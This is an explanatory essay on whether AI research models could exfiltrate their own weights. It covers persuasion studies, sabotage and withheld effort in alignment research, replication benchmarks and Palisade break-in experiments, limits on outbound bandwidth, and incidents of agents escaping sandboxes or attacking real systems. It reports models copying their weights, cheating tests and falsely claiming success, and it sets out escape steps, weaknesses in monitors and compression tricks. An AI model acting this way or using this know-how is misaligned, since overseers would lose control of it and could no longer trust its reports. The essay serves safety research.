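*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with people. Participants took a quiz while chatting with a persuader who pushed them toward a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could earn a bonus for success. Quiz takers gave the suggested answer about 68% of the time with Claude and 60% with a human. The gap was wider when the persuader pushed a wrong answer, even though quiz takers could earn money by being right.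 But the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and a professional fraudster might have done better than both them and Claude.

Personal information about staff may make a model more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran online debates among 900 people. When GPT-4 had its opponent's age, politics and similar details, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found much smaller gains from tailoring arguments in this way. Neither team tested anything like what an agent could learn about someone by working with them for months and reading their messages.

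Google DeepMind has studied whether models can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues hired people for what seemed to be an ordinary chat with a model. The model had a hidden aim, such as getting them to click a suspicious link or run unfamiliar code. These acts are small, but they are closer than a change of opinion to what a model would need from an engineer to get its weights released.

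DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India who discussed public policy, money or health with a model. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behavior. A developer that only counts manipulative sentences in a model's output could therefore misjudge the model's influence.

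OpenAI has tested persuasion without human subjects. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from a second model, which has been told it was given $100. In MakeMeSay, the first model tries to get the second to say a secret word without realizing that the word is the target. OpenAI noticed that GPT-4.5 often succeeded at MakeMePay by asking for only two or three dollars. Such tests are cheap and safe to repeat thousands of times. But the target model has no job to lose and no colleagues to consult, so success against it is weak evidence that a model could persuade an engineer.

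Phishing messages, which trick readers into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password, correspond to Leike's second route. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested tailored and generic emails on 101 participants. When AI had researched and written the email without help, 54% of recipients clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for generic junk mail. The models in that study are now more than two years old.

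Two further results concern employees with security training. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training and so benefits from alarm about phishing, reported in 2025 that its AI agents' emails had become 24% more effective against its customers' staff than those of its human experts. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns, not written by AI, to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. Training reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and by the end more than half the employees had clicked at least one bad link.

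The evidence is fairly strong that models can shift opinions and get people to click, and that basic training gives people little protection. The evidence that a model could persuade staff to release its weights is much weaker. The participants were mostly strangers who talked to a model for a few minutes about something in which they had little at stake. An engineer at an AI company knows how models work, may have been warned about exactly this request, and would be committing a serious breach of trust by agreeing to it. Those differences all make persuasion harder, but months of daily conversation and the engineer's habit of relying on the model's advice make it easier.

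### A test with insiders

A valid test would have to recruit people who resemble the engineers in question. An AI company could ask for volunteers among its technical staff, including some who handle sensitive files in their normal work, and give each of them a worthless file to keep secret. Volunteers who had not released the file by the end of the study would receive a large bonus, say a month's salary. Even this would understate the real stakes, because no company could ethically make people risk their careers.

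The volunteers would then work with an agent on ordinary tasks for two or three months. In one group, the agent would try to obtain the file at some point. In a second, a professional who tests companies' defenses by deceiving their staff would try instead, using the same text channel and information. The professional's success rate would provide a baseline, since a 3% success rate for the agent would be high compared with 1% but low compared with 30%. A third group would work with an agent that never tried to get the file, to show how often people release it by mistake.

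Consent is the hardest part of the design. Volunteers would have to know in advance that someone might try to talk them into breaking a rule, but not who or when. Knowing this would make them more suspicious than usual, which is one reason to run the study for months, so that their suspicion has time to fade. An independent ethics board should forbid threats and the use of real private information, and anyone should be able to leave without explanation. The test could therefore cover argument, payment and some kinds of deception, but not blackmail.

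Researchers would also have to decide how hard to push the model to persuade. To avoid teaching it this skill, they could give it detailed instructions and let it plan without training it on its successes. They should also keep the conversations out of future training data.

The number of volunteers limits what such a test can prove. If none of *n* people releases the file, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the true release rate is below about 3/*n*. With 30 volunteers, that limit is nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 volunteers, possibly more than the number of people who can reach the weights at any one company.

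### How small chances add up

A model that talks with the whole staff can have a good chance of persuading someone even if its chance with each person is low. Suppose that 100 employees could each send out the weights, that the model has a 1% chance of persuading each of them, and that one employee's response does not affect another's. The chance that all 100 refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the model has about a 63% chance of persuading at least one. If its chance with each person is 0.1%, the chance of persuading at least one falls to about 10%.

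Treating employees' responses as independent is a poor assumption because employees talk to each other. Suppose the model asks them one at a time until someone either agrees or reports it, and the company shuts the model down after a report. If each employee has a 1% chance of agreeing, and those who refuse have a 50% chance of reporting the request, each attempt has a 49.5% chance of ending in a report. The chance that the model succeeds before someone reports it is then 1 divided by 50.5, or about 2%. If only one refuser in ten reports the request, the chance rises to about 9%.

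Whether persuasion works depends heavily on how suspicious the request looks. Most engineers would report a threat or a bribe, and many would report a forged message if they recognized it. Far fewer would report a research model for saying, during a discussion of safety testing, that outside experts ought to be able to study its weights. The model could say this to everyone, then ask for more only from those who agreed.

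## Why such a model would be unsafe as a research assistant

Some engineers at an AI company can copy the weights, and the company trusts them not to. Leike wanted a stricter rule for models that do alignment research. He never set out his reasons as a formal argument, but his interviews and essay from 2023 contain the pieces of one:

1. Alignment research brings a model close to code, computing clusters and staff who trust it.
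2. Nobody has established that the model is aligned, because learning how to do that is part of the research.
3. If the model is misaligned and can take its weights, it can leave its developer's control.
4. The developer cannot undo an escape, but it can stop a model on its own servers once it notices the harm.
5. So, until developers can check a model's alignment, they are safer with one that is unable to leave than with one that merely seems unwilling.

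The last step is the most disputed, because a misaligned model could do great harm without going anywhere.

### Access to code, clusters and staff

A model needs little access if people give it only small pieces of research. Filan raised the worry that an automated researcher would need to plan toward long-term goals, but Leike said it would not. Staff could show it a paper they had written and ask it to suggest further experiments, then separately ask it to write the code for one of them, and later to comment on the results. Ordinary software would join the pieces. Leike was talking about goals, but the same arrangement would limit access, because a model that reads a page of results and writes a reply doesn't need an account on the cluster.

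Filan doubted that research divides so neatly, since choosing the next experiment requires some idea of the whole project's purpose. Leike agreed that staff would add broader goals and context to the instructions. Each addition gives the model more information about the company and its plans. Somebody also has to run the code the model writes, and if a person reviews every program first, the research can go no faster than that person's reviews.

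Companies have mostly prioritized speed. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on an investigation by METR, describes agents inside AI companies that work autonomously, with broad permissions, on the research and infrastructure behind the next generation of models. Even a model with no permissions could try to persuade the staff who read its answers to release its weights.

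Alignment research also carries risks because of its subject matter. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that it makes a model think about human psychology, game theory and computer security, which a narrower science would not. He considers the risk worth taking because models already learn about these subjects from internet text. A company can therefore reduce a research model's access, though this slows the work, but it cannot keep the model away from both the staff and the subject.

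### Alignment that nobody has established

Developers have some evidence that their models are not secretly working against them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The assistants had to monitor or change the behavior of an AI model, which in some scenarios was the assistant itself, and they had chances to do the work badly on purpose. The researchers found no sabotage. Two of the Claude models often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce models' autonomy, but they refused openly.

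METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage. Carlsmith also thought the models of early 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming, by which he means secretly working against their developers to gain power.

Souly and colleagues warn that they might miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is very confident it won't be caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of their scenarios, and in 36.3% when it could reason in writing first, so it may have behaved better than it would have if it hadn't suspected a test.

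METR's reassurance also depended partly on Opus 4's limited abilities. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably work on complex tasks for more than tens of minutes without help. By the following April, nine copies of a later Claude model had spent five days on an alignment problem. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

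This uncertainty would recur under Leike's plan because, as he explained to Wiblin, each model would help align a slightly stronger successor. At every stage the company would want its newest model to do the research, but it would have had the least time to study that model. Developers might gather enough evidence to trust a particular model without having solved alignment in general, and the argument would then no longer apply to that model.

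### Ability without a motive

Many engineers could steal their employer's model weights but never will. Similarly, Leike wrote that a model able to self-exfiltrate would not necessarily choose to. If ability without motive is harmless, a company could focus on giving its model good motives without limiting its abilities.

Leike argues that once a model can take its own weights, the company has to make sure it won't try to. Showing this is much harder than showing that it can't, because the model must behave well even in situations nobody thought to test. The standard is even stricter when the model does many tasks. If it tried to take its weights in only one task out of a million, and the company gave it 100,000 tasks a day, it would try about once every ten days.

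Wiblin points out in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* that a model could also take its own weights, or seize computers it has no right to, without any wish for freedom. Training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they find, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. A model that needs more computing power to finish a task might therefore take it without permission.

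In cases of misuse, the motive comes from a person, such as a spy on the staff or an outsider who hides an instruction in a document the model reads. If the model can't take its own weights, the company is protected no matter who gives the order. The premise is therefore too narrow. A company should worry about any model that can take its own weights and might want to do so or agree to do so for someone else.

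### What an escaped model could do

Leike himself raised the best objection to treating escape as a special kind of harm. He expected an escaped model to lack chips and gradually fall behind newer models. If the escaped copy is obsolete within a year or two, it might do less damage than a serious failure inside the company, even though nobody can retrieve it.

Until then, Leike thought, the model might support itself through crime and also serve paying customers, some of whom would use it for things its developer would have blocked. It might also work against efforts to make AI safer, for instance by sabotaging government regulation of rogue AI. If it tried to make itself smarter by further training, it could not be sure that the new version would share its aims, which is the same problem its developer had faced.

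Others expect escaped models to multiply. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, uncontrolled copies appear after a developer publishes a capable model's weights, and they number about 100,000 by November 2026. About 70% of them work to earn money, 20% wage cyberwar, and 3% pursue destructive aims. After a stronger model leaks, there are about a million copies in early 2027.

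These numbers come from a story and are not evidence, but they show that Leike would be wrong only if copies could earn enough to pay for more copies. Even then, hardware would limit how many could run. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of the *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, who had at first expected larger effects, concluded that a model near human level at many tasks would be so big that at most a few million copies could run.

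Leike also doubted that an escaped model would pull ahead by improving itself, because the original developer could have used the same model to make those improvements first, with far more chips. This argument fails if the developer stops training new models, as it might after finding that its models are misaligned, because the escaped copy could keep trying to improve itself.

Leike noticed that tighter security makes escape less likely but also means that any model that does escape can do more harm, because only a more capable model can get past it. Suppose models have a skill score from 0 to 100, weak security stops every model below 30, and strong security stops every model below 80. Moving from weak to strong security prevents every escape by models that score between 30 and 80, which is clearly worth doing. But the first model to escape will then score at least 80. A company should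 therefore plan for the damage that model could do, rather than the milder damage today's models would do.

The pattern is looser when an engineer sends the weights out, because the model then doesn't have to beat the security itself.

The comparison with harm inside the company assumes that the company notices the harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and remove them. METR expected that to change substantially within months. Noticing can also take time, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Turning off a model also doesn't correct the work it has already handed in.

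### Harm from a model that stays

A misaligned model might do more harm by staying and corrupting the research than by escaping. An escaped model has to find chips, money and people willing to deal with it, while one that stays already has access to all three and helps to build its successors. Making the model poor at escape would not stop it from corrupting the research.

Developers' own lists of dangers support this objection. The Anthropic report that METR reviewed in 2025 covers nine ways a model could set up a catastrophe, and only one is self-exfiltration. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview examines six main pathways. Two are self-exfiltration and a lasting rogue internal deployment. The other four concern the model's ordinary work. It could hold back effort across many safety projects, undermine a particular one, plant flaws in code for later models to exploit,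 or corrupt those models' training data.

Leike worried about this in 2023, when he told Wiblin that a model doing alignment research has a big opportunity to "nudge us into believing certain techniques are really good that actually aren't".

Suppose a company asks its research model to compare two methods of detecting lies by AI models, and the model prefers the weaker method. It tests both on examples that suit the weaker one and spends less effort setting up the stronger one, but reports every number accurately. The staff then use the weaker method to check the next model, and it misses that model's lies. This sets off no security alarms, because no files have left the company.

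Leike doubted that people checking an alignment paper written by a model would find all its flaws, and pointed out that fake research by people has sometimes survived peer review for decades. Training could make this problem worse. When people reward the work they approve of, they teach the model to avoid the mistakes they find. They want it to avoid all mistakes, but the same feedback is consistent with avoiding only the ones they find. The feedback also shows the model which kinds of mistakes its reviewers miss.

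Experiments support his doubts. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people asked to tell sabotaged safety research from honest work did barely better than chance.

Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's work. Ordinary standards are enough if the manager expects honest mistakes or some effort to look good, but a manager who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail needs much stricter ones, because a saboteur will choose errors that stay hidden long after the review. Scientists have rarely had to defend their fields against deliberate sabotage, so the past success of peer review offers limited reassurance.

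How much a saboteur can do without being caught depends on the type of research. Carlsmith thinks people can check work fairly well when it aims to raise a single number or when further experiments can test its claims. He is less hopeful about checking what he calls conceptual research, such as describing a danger that no existing model poses or arguing that a whole safety plan is sound. Reviewers can only think about such work and argue over it, and people have a poor record of settling questions that way.

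A model can also withhold its best ideas. This may be harder to detect than sabotage, which leaves flaws in the work that a careful reviewer might find. If the model hands in sound but mediocre research, the company may conclude that the problem is hard or that the model isn't very good at it.

A company that discovers corrupted research can throw it out and start again, so this harm is easier to reverse than an escape. But if the company relies on the research to train and release a much stronger model before discovering the corruption, the harm may be just as permanent.

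### Wrong research without sabotage

Some critics think even this objection focuses too much on scheming. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth criticizes research on how to use models safely even if they are trying to subvert their developers. He expects more danger from what he calls slop, meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.

In the future Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks an early research model how to align superintelligence. The model gives a plausible answer that doesn't work. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so the company believes it, goes ahead, and finds out too late. In a variant, the model flatters the alignment team by finding clever arguments for their favorite ideas. Wentworth adds that even if a company probed its model and correctly concluded that it wasn't scheming, this would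 not show that the model's answer works.

Wentworth says many researchers put the chance of a catastrophe between 2% and 20% because they think an early model is that likely to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for scheming but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how honest research could mislead a company. It considers a research program that ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. Researchers can't directly observe what that model would do with a real chance to cause a disaster, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. People are bad at such judgments, so they can't reliably train a model to make them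 well.

AI errors may also be harder to catch than human ones. Models make mistakes no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Models also produce so much work that reviewers hurry. Some errors already amount to cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. People catch many of these errors now, but they may not when the research is harder.

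Even sound papers can together support a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 20%. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions because they have the same weights.

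Researchers in other sciences recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people who make AI more capable can also recover, since they can always try again after a failure. Alignment researchers may not get another try if their mistake leads a company to release a dangerous model.

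Carlsmith is more hopeful than Wentworth. He would first automate the research that experiments can check, then use that research to improve the methods for checking everything else. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. This order seems reasonable, but it requires companies to wait for the better methods before they rely on research that nobody can yet check.

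### What survives the objection

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Wentworth that keeping early models from escaping or massively sabotaging research is still clearly worth a substantial share of the effort. He said the debate would have to settle, among other questions, whether escaped models might push companies into building a superintelligence they could not control. Wentworth answered about eight months later that they had identified their disagreement but not resolved it. He said he expects scheming by early models to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, while Shlegeris does not.

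Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company's research model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, it has a 50% chance of getting its weights out and, separately, a 50% chance of corrupting the research unnoticed. If it is aligned, it has a 20% chance of making an equally damaging honest mistake. The overall chances are 5% for escape, 5% for sabotage and 18% for an honest mistake. Training that cuts a misaligned model's chance of escape from 50% to 5% would reduce the overall chance of escape to 0.5% but leave the chances of sabotage and an honest mistake unchanged.

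A model's inability to exfiltrate itself or persuade staff to release its weights is therefore good assurance only that the company will keep control of the weights, not that the model's research is right. The company still needs that control to correct its other mistakes. If it learns that the model has been misleading it, it can turn the model off, discard the work and start again with another. None of these steps would affect a copy on someone else's server.

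The objection also limits how much research ability a company should give up for this protection. If a model that is poor at escape is also worse at finding errors in other models' research, the company may reduce a small risk while increasing a larger one.

Even after a company has shown that a research model cannot escape, it cannot assume the same of the model's successor. The research model may help write the tests of whether its successor can escape, or the software that guards the weights. If it corrupts that work, the successor may be able to escape even though every test suggests otherwise. People, or tools the model did not help build, need to check this work before they check anything else it produces.

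## Measuring whether a model could take its own weights

To run outside its developer's control, a model has to reach the machines that store its weights, move the files past the company's network controls, obtain a computer powerful enough to run them, get the copy working there, and then keep it running while people try to shut it down. By Leike's definition, self-exfiltration is complete after the second step, because the developer has already lost control of the files. Most published tests concern the last three steps, which determine whether the escaped copy can do anything.

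Testers often score each step separately. Separate tests are cheaper and safer than a full escape attempt, and they show which steps a model fails. If a model fails the first step of a full attempt, testers don't learn how it would have done on the other four.

### From separate steps to a whole escape

Suppose a model succeeds at the five steps 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. Its average score is 70%, but it must complete all five steps to escape. If the steps are independent, it does so in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 15%, of its attempts.

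That calculation allows the agent only one try per step. If it can try each step up to three times and failures have no consequences, its chance of completing all five rises to about 79%. If the company notices the first failure and shuts the agent down, the chance is 15% again.

The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, so multiplying their success rates gives 25%. If both always work on badly run networks and never on well-run ones, and half of all networks are badly run, the true rate is 50%. Multiplying overestimates the rate when testers start every step from a tidy setup they prepared themselves. In a real attempt, the agent has to continue from whatever the last step left behind, perhaps with a nearly full disk and a working memory crowded with the record of earlier mistakes.

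### RepliBench

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that scores the steps separately. Its 20 families of tasks cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it there. Some tasks require an agent to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts scores about 52% (1 − 0.93^10). This is a sensible measure for a model that can keep trying unnoticed, but it greatly overstates the chance of success for one that gets caught the first time it fails.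 AISI also never had a model perform the tasks as one continuous sequence.

AISI later ran 11 of the 20 evaluations on a series of models. *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model of early 2023 scored below 5%, while two models from summer 2025 scored above 60%. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try. In *SOCK*, a second set of tests from 2025, agents also faced serious obstacles to lasting replication, partly because they lost track of earlier work.

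### Palisade's break-in experiments

Researchers at Fudan University had already tested replication from start to finish. In one study, an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target computer beforehand. This limitation resembles the LessWrong complaint that the agents in an earlier Fudan paper had only copied a working installation into another folder.

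Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, required its agents to break into a computer before copying weights to it. In experiments that Air and colleagues published in May 2026, each agent started on a computer that held a set of weights. The researchers told it to take over a second computer, copy the weights there, and get the copy to answer questions.

The second computer was deliberately made easy to take over. It had one common type of security flaw and none of the defensive software a company would normally run. Its login details were easier to get than they usually are in practice. It also had the expensive chips needed to run the copy, and the agent knew its address from the start.

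Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. The first four cover the break-in, from finding the vulnerable application to gaining full control of the computer. In the other four, the agent finds the weights, copies them, starts the software that runs them, and gets an answer from the new copy. A run counts as a success only if the agent reaches the eighth.

The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures would cut its success rate from 33% to 15%. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of capability, because a refusal reflects willingness rather than ability, and some Qwen models that refused one version of the instructions accepted another.

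| Model | Released | Took control of the computer | Copied the weights | Got the copy to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94% | 81% | 33% |

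The oldest models in the table could already break in almost every time. Nearly all the later progress was in moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run. A test that scored only the hacking would have given GPT-5 96%, although it never produced a working copy. It would also have shown no improvement between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, while the rate of complete success rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Each of those two rates is based on 36 runs, so neither is precise (the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is roughly 65% to 90%), but the gap is much too large to be luck.

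The Claude and GPT agents copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone can download, rather than their own. Their own weights stayed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, and no run tested whether an agent could reach them. In some successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first computer. It could not do that with a model whose weights are secret. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install someone else's model on a poorly guarded machine, and provides very little evidence about whether it could copy its own weights off Anthropic's servers.

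Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 19% of 47 runs, and the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33% of 48. The researchers split the work between two agents because one would have run out of working memory. With the larger model, more runs failed at the handover between agents than at any other step. The first agent took full control of the target in 30 runs, but the second found the files to copy in only 12 of them. Separate tests of the break-in and the copying would have missed these failures.

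Palisade also let finished copies attack further computers. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 9% of the time at the second computer and 6% at the third, with the researchers restarting each stage from a saved success. Multiplying these rates by the success rate at the first computer gives about a one in a thousand chance of completing the chain unaided. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B did complete a chain without human help, spreading from a single instruction through three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers don't report how often such runs succeed.

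### Later results

An agent that fails often can still spread widely if it has time to try again. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, using a freely available AI model small enough to run on a single chip. Such models write faulty code and repeat attacks that have failed, so the researchers built a harness that gave the model the technical knowledge it lacked. They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common flaws. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8%, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

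In research for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026) tested whether models could replicate themselves on cheap household devices. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. The tests were simplified, and Reuters reported that the researchers had removed some security steps (*AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

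These results suggest the last three steps are a weak barrier. Models that anyone can download can already copy themselves onto poorly defended machines, although finding such a machine with the right chips would be harder outside the laboratory. A company that wants to secure its research model's weights has to rely mainly on the first two steps, which none of these experiments tested against a real AI company.

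Developers have meanwhile stopped using replication scores to decide what they may release. Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, as Air and colleagues recount. Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for stricter safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

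### Testing against a company's real defenses

Leike wanted developers to measure self-exfiltration against their own security, since a model that could escape from one company might fail at another. The result goes out of date when either the model or the defenses change. If a company loosens its controls to speed up research, escape becomes easier for its existing model, even without further training.

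Tests on toy targets can overstate or understate the danger. They overstate it because they leave out most of the defenses around real weights, such as separate networks, limits on outgoing data, and staff who investigate alarms. They understate it because they leave out a research model's advantages. An agent that has worked on a company's code for months may know how its systems fit together, have legitimate access to some of them, and have written part of the monitoring software. If an agent without these advantages failed on a well-defended practice network, that would not show that the research model would fail too.

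Some experiments offer a model its own weights, or weights presented as its own. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers then gave the model an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials. Because the researchers supplied the opportunity, the result concerns the model's propensity to take its weights, not its ability to create such an opportunity itself.

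A company could test this ability directly with a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and stored on servers with the same protection. Agents would try to move the decoy to a computer that the company owned outside its normal network, while the security staff worked as usual without knowing when the test would happen. If the decoy arrived, the company would have lost nothing of value and could study the route and close it. It would have to keep records of successful attempts out of later training data so that its next model didn't learn from them how to escape.

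The closest published attempt to measure this is METR's exercise inside Anthropic, which covered rogue internal deployments rather than stolen weights. Wiblin reports that the tester, David Rein, found several weaknesses a model could exploit, including overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that nobody monitored, and monitors that were easy to fool. Rein also found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. A company with such weaknesses is relying on its model's incompetence, and the next model may be more competent. When Wiblin spoke in May 2026, METR planned to begin a second round within months.

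OpenAI has since had agents running on its strongest models attack the sandboxes it uses for training and testing. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one underneath. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. This is much better evidence than a score on a toy target, since the company relied on these defenses. But an agent that escapes a sandbox still has to reach the inference servers, so the results do not show how often a model could exfiltrate itself.

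### How long it takes to send the weights

Limiting outgoing bandwidth would slow a model's attempt to send out its weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. Even the 119-gigabyte Qwen model, which Palisade's agents could copy and set up within an hour, would take 11 days to send at the slower speed.

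Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes them as restrictions on outbound traffic to prevent the theft of a complete set of weights. Anthropic's own report lists them alongside a rule that two people must authorize certain actions. The announcement did not give the maximum transfer speed. In a passage that the website AI for Less Suffering reproduces, Anthropic said it expected to eventually set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network.

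A long transfer time helps the company only if somebody is likely to notice the transfer. Suppose the company has a 2% chance each day of detecting it. A thief who needs 93 days then has about a 15% chance of finishing undetected. If compression shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, the transfer takes 23 days and the chance rises to about 63%. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a similar model to make the point that the size of the file on the company's disks overstates how much a thief has to send.

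The calculation also assumes that the limit covers all data leaving the building. If a company sets a separate limit for each connection, ten connections can carry ten times as much. A limit on network traffic would also not slow an engineer whom a model had persuaded to carry the weights out on a portable drive.

A limit on the total data leaving a data center can be very strong, though. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the attack. For the trillion-weight model, that is 1% of the uncompressed file. But answers to customers have to leave through the same connections, so a tight limit can cut off legitimate users. The paper suggests compressing the answers, since text shrinks far more than weights do, and setting the tightest limits for the most capable models. A tight limit should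 suit a research model particularly well if the model works only for the company's staff on its internal network, because it then has no outside customers and very little reason to send anything out.

### When the test is the danger

A realistic escape test gives a model a motive to break out and the tools to do it, often with its usual safeguards turned off. If the containment has a flaw, a capable model may find it and continue outside the test environment. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when a hacking test led them to attack Hugging Face.

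Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests that year, but they did not have to escape first. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that helped run the tests, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. The models were running without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies to its public products.

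Anthropic then looked for similar cases in about 481 million records of its models' work. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic says the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. All four came from tests built by the same partner. The search was wide, but it depended on a Claude model to judge what other Claude models had done.

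Over the following months OpenAI changed how it runs training and tests. In August it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest category of hacking risk.

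The stronger environments still had gaps. On September 20 a model in training got through one of them and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training for 11 days. On September 28 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October the company ended live internet access during frontier training. Its agents now browse a large stored collection of web pages instead.

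By November OpenAI had concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. It now also monitors every internal use of a model that has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the industry's ability to detect a loss of control has still not kept up with its models. OpenAI took a week that summer to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which supports her argument.

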